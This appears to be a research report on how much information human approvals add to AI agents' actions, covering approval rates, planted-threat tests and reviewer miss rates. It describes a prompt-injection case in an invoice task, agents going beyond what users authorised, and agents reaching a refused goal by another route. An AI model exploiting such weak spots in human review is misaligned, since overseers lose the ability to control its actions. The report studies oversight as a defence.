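# How Much Information Human Approvals Add to AI Agents' Decisions

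## What is a human approval of an agent's action, and what could it add?

A human approval is a person's decision to let an AI agent go ahead with an action it has proposed. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. Many agents stop before some of these actions and wait for a person to answer yes or no. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found such a stop in 15 of them. The person's answer may prevent a harmful action, but it may also change nothing if the person approves every request or objects only to actions that software would have blocked anyway.

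The idea of a "human in the loop" is older than AI agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace it to aviation, where an operator has to prevent accidents, to autonomous weapons, where a person has to authorise consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses serve as training data. In agent products, these jobs tend to fall to the user, who is supposed to guard against the agent while also wanting it to finish the task.

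### How an approval gate works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, which on its own only produces text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model becomes an agent. The model receives a list of tools and uses one by writing a "tool call", a structured request with the tool's name and the details. A separate program, the harness, executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then issues its next call. This loop can run hundreds of times in one session. The approval gate is in the harness, between the call and its execution.

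OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a customer-support agent with a tool for cancelling orders, which the developer has marked as needing approval. When the model responds to a customer's request by issuing a call to cancel order 123, the software records an interruption instead of executing the call. It saves the state of the run and passes the pending call to the application, which can show it to a reviewer. After the reviewer approves or rejects the call, possibly much later, the run resumes from where it stopped, and the tool cancels the order only if the call was approved.

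After a rejection, the agent can often try something else. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a setting in its coding agent Codex, a second AI model answers the same requests a person would, under the same limits on what the agent may touch. When a request is denied, the harness returns the reason along with an instruction not to reach the same outcome by a workaround, and either to find a materially safer way or to stop and ask the user.

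The amount of information a reviewer sees varies widely. Wang and colleagues found some prompts that ask for permission with no context and others that preview every changed line in a file. Most prompts in everyday products show one line of raw command text, which can give the reviewer very little information. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but as Zhong and colleagues point out, approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

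### Units of approval

People most often approve a single command, but some products ask for one decision on a batch of related operations, or on a plan before any work starts. A plan is easier to read than fifty commands but shows less detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of the later calls.

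Reviewers can also judge a finished result. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds all of an agent's changes until the user accepts or discards them, so the user reviews what the commands did rather than how they were worded. This only works for changes that can wait. Nobody can take back a password once the agent has read it and passed it on, so the system still asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

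An approval can also create a standing rule. *Configure permissions*, a manual page for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes a "Yes, don't ask again" option. For file edits, the permission lasts until the session ends; for a shell command, it is permanent within that project directory. The user thus approves future actions without seeing them, and the rule can cover more than the user expects. For example, a rule that allows anything beginning with `devbox run` (a wrapper that launches other programs) also allows a deletion command typed after those words. One "approval" in a log may therefore stand for one action or for thousands.

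Someone also has to choose which actions need human approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every step of a long chain, and recommends matching human decisions to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, sort actions into twelve classes on roughly that basis, with reading a record near one end and wiring money near the other. If reviewers see only the riskier classes, a larger share of the actions they review will probably be bad.

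### Four outcomes

An action is good or bad, and the reviewer approves it or rejects it. That gives four possible outcomes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight in this way, borrowing from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer can tell a real signal from noise. Three numbers describe what happens at a gate:

- the base rate, π, is the share of proposed actions that are bad;
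- the catch rate, d, is the share of bad actions that the reviewer rejects;
- the false-rejection rate, f, is the share of good actions that the reviewer rejects.

Here is an invented reviewer who has dealt with 1,000 proposed actions, 10 of them bad.

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Good actions | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| All actions | 26 | 974 | 1,000 |

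So π is 10/1,000, or 1%; d is 6/10, or 60%; and f is 20/990, about 2%. This reviewer rarely rejects a good action, but 20 of the 26 rejections still fall on good actions because there are 99 good actions for every bad one. The overall approval rate is 97.4%, close to the 97% that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives for permission prompts in Claude Code, but many different tables would produce the same percentage.

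Describing a reviewer requires both d and f, since anyone can reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting everything. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports both for this reason. In its experiment, the 20 volunteers who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the legitimate ones, which makes d 45% and f about 8%. But half the requests were unsafe, and people who see a bad action every other time may well be more alert than people who see one in a thousand. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes the standard design for a gate as relying on a reviewer who is always available and always reliable, which means a d of 100% and an f of zero.

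All of this assumes a standard for what makes an action bad, and that standard often depends on more than the action itself. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An attacker has hidden instructions in a vendor's note, which lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine. The action is bad only because the user had said to send nothing but summary totals. A workable definition is that an action is bad if the person in charge would not want it to happen if they knew its effects.

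### Three separate questions

**Does the verdict vary with the quality of the action?** It does if d is larger than f. For the reviewer in the table, an action has a 1% chance of being bad before the verdict. That chance rises to 6 in 26, or 23%, after a rejection and falls to 4 in 974, or 0.4%, after an approval. If d and f were equal, it would stay at 1% whatever the verdict. The familiar example is the rubber stamp, an approval that the reviewer would have given whether the action was good or bad. Hsu and colleagues test for this when they grade financial agents. They count a deployment as one where people approve every material action only if the logs show reviewers taking time, sometimes editing proposals and sometimes rejecting them. If the logs show reflexive acceptance, they move the deployment to a more autonomous grade, whatever its settings. However, time and edits are signs of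 attention, and a reviewer can examine a bad action carefully and still approve it.

**Does the verdict add information that the agent and the automated checks lacked?** A verdict can vary with quality and still be redundant. Suppose a reviewer rejects every command that would delete files outside the project folder and approves the rest, and a filter in the harness blocks exactly the same commands. The reviewer's d may be high and f low, yet removing the reviewer would change nothing. Formally, the verdict adds information if it changes the probability that an action is bad, given everything the software has already registered. An experiment by Anthropic came near to this situation. Paid testers rejected 143 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, and the company's automated classifier blocked all but 6 of those 143. Anthropic published the result as part of its case for the classifier, and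 the testers worked in a prepared environment, so they had less to contribute than users reviewing an agent in their own files.

**Does the verdict make the result better?** A reviewer's verdict can add information without improving the outcome. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, after which the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the boundary those refusals were meant to set. The refusals added information because only the practitioner knew of the objection. But if the practitioner objected to the agent's goal, and the agent achieved it another way, the refusals did not improve the outcome. Most prompts let the user refuse a single action but not rule out an approach. A rejection can also fail because the approval gate is broken. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*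 (2026) describes a gate that stopped enforcing anything when a required program was missing, so even a well-founded rejection could not be relied on to stop the action. The EU's data protection supervisor defines human oversight as effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025).

### Where a reviewer's private knowledge comes from

A reviewer's verdict can add information only if the reviewer has information the agent lacks. Wang and colleagues argue that users nearly always do, because their instructions to agents are imprecise. For example, whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a folder depends on how the user works and what they keep there. If the instructions don't cover this, even a more capable model can only guess.

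A human approver may also know context that the agent lacks. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) imagine a system that calculates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available if needed. That assumption is reasonable for most patients, but a physician who knows that a patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions should question the estimate. Such facts are common in organisations. For example, an accounts clerk may know that the firm is disputing a supplier's bill and shouldn't pay it this week, even though the payment system lists it as due.

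A reviewer's private knowledge helps only if the reviewer can connect it to the action on the screen. In the invoice case, the user knew about the restriction and the event log recorded the source of report.csv's contents, but the prompt showed only a file name and a recipient, which gave the user no reason to connect the restriction to the file.

Users can also share their private knowledge with the system. Once a user has written "summary totals only" into a policy, a program can check actions against it. None of the 21 products Wang and colleagues examined used a model to check each action against the user's intent, which they took as strong evidence for the human reviewer. That evidence soon became outdated, because in August 2026 Anthropic made a classifier that does this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Their argument about missing information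 still holds, but only for things that nobody has told the system and that it cannot look up.

### What an approval can do without carrying information

Some people want human approval for reasons other than better decisions. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human in the loop, and only some of them involve correcting errors.

Consent is the clearest example of what a human approval can add to an agent's action. A customer who approves a payment from their own account authorises it, which matters even if the agent would have proposed the right payment every time. The approval matters less if the customer had no way of knowing what the payment was for.

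An approval also assigns responsibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal control system for agents that records each approval against a named person, so that someone is responsible even for an approval given without thought. Crootof and colleagues are wary of using approvals to assign responsibility. A person who has the authority, information and time to decide can fairly answer for the decision. Without those, the person becomes what they call a "liability sponge", a term from earlier work on aviation, and takes blame that belongs to the people who designed or deployed the system. Crootof and colleagues also suspect that many humans in the loop are there mainly to show that somebody did something about the risk.

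Finally, approval slows things down, sometimes on purpose. Crootof and colleagues mention that regulators could curb high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve each trade. While an agent waits for approval, its user has a chance to notice a problem elsewhere in the task. This delay does not depend on anyone's judgement of the action, so a timer could also provide it.

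## What can approval and rejection rates show?

Approval rates are easy to collect because the software that runs a gate can log every approval and rejection. Anthropic has published several sets of figures for Claude Code, which people mostly use for software engineering.

### Usage figures for Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. In May, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gave "roughly 93%", citing telemetry, the usage data that the software sends back. In August, an Anthropic post put the acceptance rate at 97% and reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic did not say how many prompts these percentages cover or over what period. The fall in rejections from 7% to 3% could mean that people were paying less attention, that the model had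 improved, or that different commands were triggering prompts.

Many actions never trigger an approval prompt. Claude Code reads and searches files without asking, and users can create standing rules ("allow-rules") for other actions. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands as of June 2026, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules were very broad, with 5% of users allowing any shell command and another 43% allowing any command to an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code it receives. It is unclear whether those are percentages of all active users or only of users with rules, so either about 48% or about 24% of active users had given the agent almost unlimited permission. Sixty-two percent of users had either turned on bypass mode, which skips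 prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how habits differ with experience among people who had signed up since 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

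That may be right, but the comparison does not follow the same people over time. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out must have averaged about five a day since signing up. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred automation from the start.

### One equation, three unknowns

A rejection rate combines rejections of bad actions with rejections of good ones. Suppose an agent proposes N actions, of which πN are bad. The reviewer rejects a share d of the bad actions, which makes πdN rejections. The remaining (1 − π)N actions are good, and the reviewer rejects a share f of those, adding (1 − π)fN. Dividing the total by N gives the rejection rate:

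r = πd + (1 − π)f

For the reviewer in the earlier example, who rejected 26 of 1,000 actions, the two terms are 0.6% and 2%.

The log gives r but not the other three numbers, so very different reviewers can have the same rejection rate. The three reviewers below each reject 3% of a million proposed actions.

| Reviewer | Bad actions | Bad, rejected | Bad, approved | Good, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
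| Flawless: π = 3%, d = 100%, f = 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Random: π = 3%, d = f = 3% | 30,000 | 900 | 29,100 | 29,100 |
| Weak: π = 0.1%, d = 13.6%, f ≈ 2.99% | 1,000 | 136 | 864 | 29,864 |

Anthropic measured the weak reviewer's 13.6% catch rate by showing planted dangerous commands to paid testers. The 0.1% base rate is an assumption. With these two numbers, f is (0.03 − 0.001 × 0.136)/0.999, or about 2.99%.

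The random reviewer's verdicts carry no information, because d equals f. The weak reviewer is about four and a half times as likely to reject a bad action as a good one, but still approves 864 of the 1,000 bad actions. More than 99% of the weak reviewer's rejections are of good actions. Someone who saw only the approval rate could not tell either reviewer from the flawless one.

### What the rate does establish

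The equation still puts an upper limit on the catch rate d. Since (1 − π)f cannot be negative, πd cannot be larger than r, so d is at most r/π. If 6% of proposed actions are bad and reviewers reject 3% of all actions, they catch at most half of the bad ones, and at least 3% of all proposed actions are bad but approved. Reviewers catch half only if they never reject a good action. If they reject just 1% of the good ones, their catch rate is (3% − 0.94%)/6%, or about 34%.

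This limit is only useful when bad actions are more common than rejections. With a base rate of 0.1% and a rejection rate of 3%, r/π is 30, so the catch rate could be anything from zero to 100%. The false-rejection rate f, however, must lie between 2.90%, if the reviewer catches every bad action, and 3.00%, if the reviewer catches none. So when bad actions are rare, a rejection rate mostly measures how often people reject good actions.

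A rejection rate can depend more on how many commands are threats than on how well the reviewer catches them. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) collected 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66.3% of them. Even if players never blocked a safe command, they would reject about 22.5% of commands, more than seven times the rate in Claude Code. If only 0.1% of commands were threats, the same catch rate would add less than 0.07 percentage points to the rejection rate.

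This depends on what counts as a bad action. If "bad" means dangerous, 0.1% may be a reasonable guess at the base rate for a coding agent. If it means "not what the user wanted", the base rate could be several per cent, and many of the rejections that looked false would be correct. For example, rejecting a harmless command because it would install the wrong library is a mistake under the first definition but correct under the second.

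### Does a high approval rate mean that nobody is looking?

A high approval rate is weak evidence that users approve requests without reading them, because careful users who see mostly good commands would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic wrote in August that a 97% approval rate suggests many users are "clicking through reflexively", though it allowed that most prompts are likely to be for safe, routine commands. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, writing that "confirmation fatigue is real". They may well be right about users. But if one command in a thousand is bad, a reviewer who reads everything and never makes a mistake will approve 99.9% of requests, which is more than real users do.

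It is hard to say how safe the commands are. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, based on almost a million calls made through its public API, which lets other companies' software use its models. However, the sample includes calls that would never trigger an approval prompt, Claude did the classifying, and a reversible action can still be bad.

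Anthropic tested its classifier on real "overeager" actions, in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised. It had only 52 of them, because each one required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session. The small number is another hint that such actions are rare. But each action was included because an employee had refused it or because it was flagged afterwards, so the set could not include a dangerous action that someone approved and nobody noticed.

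The rejection rate also depends on which commands trigger a prompt. When Anthropic added a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a command can reach, the number of permission prompts fell by 84%. For example, a user might have rejected 30 of 1,000 prompts before the sandbox. If the sandbox removes 840 prompts that this user would have approved, the same 30 rejections come out of 160 prompts, and the rejection rate rises from 3% to almost 19% even though the user is no more attentive. Broad allow-rules can lower the rate, because they may also let through commands that the user would have rejected.

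For the same reason, a gate's catch rate may be a poor measure of how much protection it gives. If half of all bad actions run without review, under a standing rule or in bypass mode, a reviewer who catches 60% of the bad actions they are shown stops only 30% of the total.

A third explanation for an approval is that the reviewer was paying attention but couldn't tell what the command would do. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026, and judged that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including a few of the same cases, the prompt did not show what the command would do, so a careful reader might have approved it too. Because the study covers only reports of misuse, it can't be used to estimate how common each problem is in ordinary use.

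Researchers can separate deference from honest agreement by varying what the agent recommends. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. In an ordinary log, 86% agreement could be due to good advice, but the random assignment rules out that explanation here. If a decision had two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time. The analysts were not necessarily wrong, since questions like these often have more than one reasonable answer. They were also choosing between options, which is different from answering a permission prompt.

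### Plans and commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of commands, so they don't approve everything. Anthropic presents the gap as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. But plans and commands probably differ greatly in how often they deserve rejection, so a rejection rate thirteen times as high doesn't mean that users read plans thirteen times as carefully.

A reviewer who is equally good at judging plans and commands could still reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands. If the reviewer rejects 90% of unwanted items and 1% of wanted ones, this would happen if about 43% of plans and 2% of commands were unwanted. A gap that large is plausible because a plan bundles many choices, and the user may object to any one of them. If each of a plan's twenty steps independently has a 2.25% chance of being unwanted, there is a 37% chance that at least one of them is.

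Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Users are therefore most likely to have an opinion about the plan. Once they have agreed to it, the commands that carry it out should surprise them less.

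Rejecting a plan can also mean something different from rejecting a command, because the user may only want a second draft. To find out whether people pay more attention to plans than to commands, researchers would need to compare how often people catch plans and commands already known to be bad.

### Other measures in the logs

**Decision time** is most informative when it is very short. Nobody can read a forty-line script in half a second, so an instant approval of one is good evidence that the reviewer did not read it. This doesn't apply to `git status`, a harmless command that programmers use all day and can recognise instantly. Long times are harder to interpret because the reviewer may not have spent them thinking about the request. Fortin (2026) summarises, in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, a study that Anthropic published in October of its own workforce.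 Interactive Claude sessions in the study spent about 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person. Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* that this includes time when people have gone home for the night. It also includes time when they are busy answering another agent.

Total reading time is a better check. According to Fortin, even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need more than half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. If a log shows that people approved more text than they had time to read, they didn't read all of it, regardless of the time recorded for each prompt.

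Edits are stronger evidence that a reviewer read at least part of the request. If a clerk changes the amount on a payment before approving it, the clerk must have looked at the amount, though not necessarily at the account number. The approval rate can hide such edits, because a log that records only the final answer counts them as approvals. Such a log also leaves out corrections made after approval, such as when a user approves a file change and then fixes it by hand.

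**Interruptions** include objections that never appear as rejected prompts. Users who have turned on automatic approval have no prompts to reject, so they can only stop the agent by interrupting it. Part of the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns may therefore come from users interrupting where they would previously have rejected a prompt. Most interruptions seem to have little to do with safety. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them, and the most common reasons were that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and that the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have done that.

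Fewer interruptions aren't necessarily a bad sign. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so staff may have had less to correct.

Reviewers' reasons for rejecting actions help explain a rejection rate. If 28 of every 30 rejections are about coding style, for example, a company knows that its 3% rejection rate mostly reflects users' preferences. But the reasons only describe problems that reviewers noticed, so they don't cover the bad actions that reviewers approved.

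An audit of ordinary logs can fill that gap. An auditor takes random samples of rejected and approved actions and works out which were bad. If b is the bad share of the rejected actions and a is the bad share of the approved ones, then the bad share of all actions is π = rb + (1 − r)a, where r is the rejection rate, and the catch rate is d = rb/π. This works provided the auditor can recognise a bad action better than the original reviewer could, but it can take a lot of work. For the weak reviewer in the table, only about one approved action in 1,100 is bad, so an auditor would need to examine about 11,000 approvals to find ten misses.

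### What happens when a measure becomes a target

A company worried that reviewers approve requests without checking them might require reviewers to reject at least 5% of requests. The weak reviewer could meet this target by rejecting another 20,000 good actions per million, without catching any more bad ones. A product team that wants a high approval rate can ask permission for things nobody would refuse, or split one risky operation into ten steps that each look harmless.

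The other measures are no harder to game. Reviewers can meet a minimum decision time by leaving the prompt open while they do something else. They can fill a quota of edits by rewording code comments, and if they have to give reasons, they can pick the first one on the menu. They can add interruptions by stopping the agent and immediately telling it to continue. If managers want fewer interruptions or less waiting instead, the simplest solution is to turn on bypass mode, which also removes any record of what people would have rejected.

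Reviewers can easily inflate even the catch rate if nobody checks false rejections. In Wauters's game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Some of the others caught every threat by blocking every command.

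## How often do reviewers catch a bad action planted among good ones?

Searching a log for bad actions that reviewers approved takes a lot of work. A planted test avoids the search by using actions the tester already knows are bad. The tester puts one among the real requests, makes sure it cannot run even if the reviewer approves it, and records the reviewer's decision. The share of planted actions that reviewers reject is an estimate of their catch rate, d.

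### How to run a planted test

The tester first needs bad actions that could plausibly come up in the work. Past incidents and requests that users refused are good sources. Hsu and colleagues, who call the method "habituation testing", suggest proposals that are clearly wrong but harmless. For a bank's agent, that might be a payment with the right payee and the wrong amount. The action should also fit the task. A command to wipe a database looks odd during a job about fonts, so a reviewer who notices it there might still miss it during a database migration.

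The harness then shows the reviewer the planted request in place of a real one. If the reviewer approves the planted request, the harness has to discard it. Either way, the harness should then show the real request and hide the verdict on the planted one from the agent, which would otherwise react to a refusal of something it never proposed.

The test also needs good actions, to measure false rejections, and these should resemble the bad ones. Suppose a reviewer rejects every command that deletes something. This reviewer will catch every planted deletion, and if the good actions are mostly commands like `git status`, the false-rejection rate f will be close to zero. The tester would discover that the reviewer can't tell good deletions from bad ones only by including legitimate deletions. These may be rare among ordinary requests, so the tester may have to plant them too.

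Hossain and colleagues gave each reviewer six malicious requests and six benign ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used a similar mix for everyday tasks. In one arm, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of the 18 actions that an assistant proposed during a simulated day. The assistant's tasks required eleven of these, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants blocked about 60% of the seven and allowed 94% of the eleven, so d was about 60% and f about 6%.

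Catch rates varied widely between actions. Only 4 of the 34 participants stopped the assistant from calling the airport to confirm a flight, while 27 stopped it from posting publicly that the user was travelling. Many participants may have been glad of the airport call, even though the user hadn't asked for it, so it is debatable whether it should count as a bad action. Because there were only seven planted actions, excluding the call would have raised the average catch rate by eight percentage points, to 68%.

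### The precedent in airport screening

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats since around 2000. While a screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to one of them and records whether the screener reports it. The industry calls this threat image projection. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the version then arriving at US airports, which stored each screener's responses for the aviation regulator and could also show an entirely fictitious bag. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea of planted tests to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

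Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a fake threat to 2.9% of the X-ray images of bags. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned immediately whether it was fake. If it was, the screener had to examine the same bag again without it.

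The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Buser and colleagues used 1,184 of these covert tests to check whether planted tests predict real performance. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a smuggled item. However, screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they caught of the planted images. A planted test can therefore show which screeners are better, or whether a team is improving, while overstating how many real threats they would catch.

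One likely reason is that some of the fake images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scenario. The weapon might float at an odd angle or appear to pass through the heel of a shoe. Such problems affected 65% of the images in which the weapon lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those in which it was inside a bag. A planted command could be similarly unrealistic if it named a folder that doesn't exist in the project. Anyone who knew the project would reject it, but that would be weak evidence that they could spot a real threat.

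Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false-rejection rate. The system kept only a total count of the ordinary bags that screeners rejected, and many of those broke some other rule, such as the limit on liquids. A company that plants bad commands won't be able to calculate this rate either unless it checks which of the other rejections were justified.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

For a test that Anthropic reported in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did not run it.

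The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. For a catch rate d measured on n independent tests, the standard error is

√(d(1 − d)/n)

which here is √(0.136 × 0.864/1,053), or about 1.06 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 2.1 points, so it runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%. Even at the top of that range, testers would have approved more than five out of six dangerous commands.

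That interval accounts only for chance variation in which testers took part, not for the choice of commands. Anthropic did not say how many different commands it used or what they were. In Yan's study, catch rates for individual planted actions ranged from 12% to 79%, so a different set of commands might have given a noticeably different result.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. The comparison is fair if Anthropic chose the command's position at random, but it did not say whether it did. If it didn't, the late group could contain more people who were rushing through prompts from the start.

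The size of the late group also matters, and Anthropic did not publish it. If the group included 200 testers who had already seen 50 prompts, a 5% catch rate would mean 10 catches, with a confidence interval from about 2% to 9%, and the decline would be clear. If it included only 40, the same rate would mean 2 catches, and the interval would reach 17%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a deleted file and knew less about which commands were normal. Both probably lowered the catch rate. But the testers also knew they were being watched, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which probably raised it. A developer at work might do better than 13.6% on a command that threatens their own files and worse on one whose danger is hard to see.

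The most important missing number is the false-rejection rate, f, which is the share of ordinary commands that testers rejected. The testers also answered ordinary prompts, so their logs should be enough to calculate f, but Anthropic gave only the catch rate. If testers rejected 1% of ordinary commands, a rejection was rare but strong evidence that a command was bad, whereas if they rejected 13.6%, the same share as of the bad ones, they were rejecting at random.

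Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which it published to support its own automated reviewer. The same post reported that teams using that reviewer produce about 25% more proposed code changes. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic did not report how many of the testers' ordinary commands it would have blocked. These limitations don't cast doubt on the 143 catches, but it would be very useful for someone without a commercial interest to repeat the test and publish both block rates.

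### Why other tests find higher catch rates

Reviewers in other planted tests caught far more. Yan's participants caught about 60% of bad actions, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 45% with a conventional prompt, and the average player in Wauters's browser game caught 66%. The gap is wider for obvious threats. Wauters's players caught 88.3% of plainly destructive commands such as `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the machine, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the commands that the company considered clearly dangerous.

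Two differences probably explain much of the gap. Between a third and a half of the requests in the other three tests were bad, so attentive reviewers would soon learn to expect them, while Anthropic's test had only one planted command in a whole session. Reviewers in those three tests also only had to judge requests, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding done. Real users are in a similar position to Anthropic's testers, so their catch rate for obvious dangers is probably closer to 13.6% than to 66%.

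People can catch more than 13.6% of threats even when threats are rare. Airport screeners saw a fake threat in about 3% of bags and still found 79% of the items that people tried to smuggle past them. But screeners do this as their job, with training and certification. They usually change position about every 20 minutes, and they know that the software is testing them. Few people who approve an agent's commands work under similar conditions.

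### Reviewers who check and still miss

A reviewer can reject an obviously dangerous command by doing little more than reading it, but has to investigate to catch bad actions that look fine at first. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two of the tasks, made a mistake that failed the automatic checks in another two, and made a mistake that passed the checks in the last two, which the researchers call a "silent defect". Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent before handing the work over.

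One participant did nothing on the last silent-defect task, which left 71 attempts. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39%. The researchers used recordings, messages and test runs to work out how far each attempt got.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Checked beyond the required tests | 65 | 6 relied on the required tests |
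| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 made only general checks; 2 fixed the defect another way |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 examined a different risk |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 did not see what the evidence meant |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 did not manage to fix it |

Of the 43 failures, only 6 came from people who did no checking of their own. More than half came from people who checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. A log would record activity in all of these cases.

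One task shows why general checks were not enough. The agent had to add up a gym member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled amounts, but its code ignored refunds. The code still worked on the supplied example, and would also have worked on a test with a cancelled charge. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the total was zero, but coming up with that test requires thinking about how this particular task could go wrong.

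Participants rarely knew when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round of three tasks, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second), so asking reviewers how sure they are would be a poor way to find their misses. Time spent was a better indicator. Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average and failures took 5.8, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect.

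The results also depended strongly on the defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only 1 of 12 fixed a program that merged back-to-back gym classes because it used `<=` where it needed `<`. The 39% is an average over six defects that the researchers chose, so it isn't a general catch rate for code review. Skill seemed to matter too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but those groups had only six and seven people. People who used AI agents more often did no better.

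Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first solutions had done. About 91% of attempts included extra checks in both rounds, but the share that examined a risk specific to the task rose from 50% to 63%. One participant said that failing a task had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". This learning benefits anyone running planted tests but also complicates their results, because later tests measure how well reviewers do when they expect a trap.

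The extra caution may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

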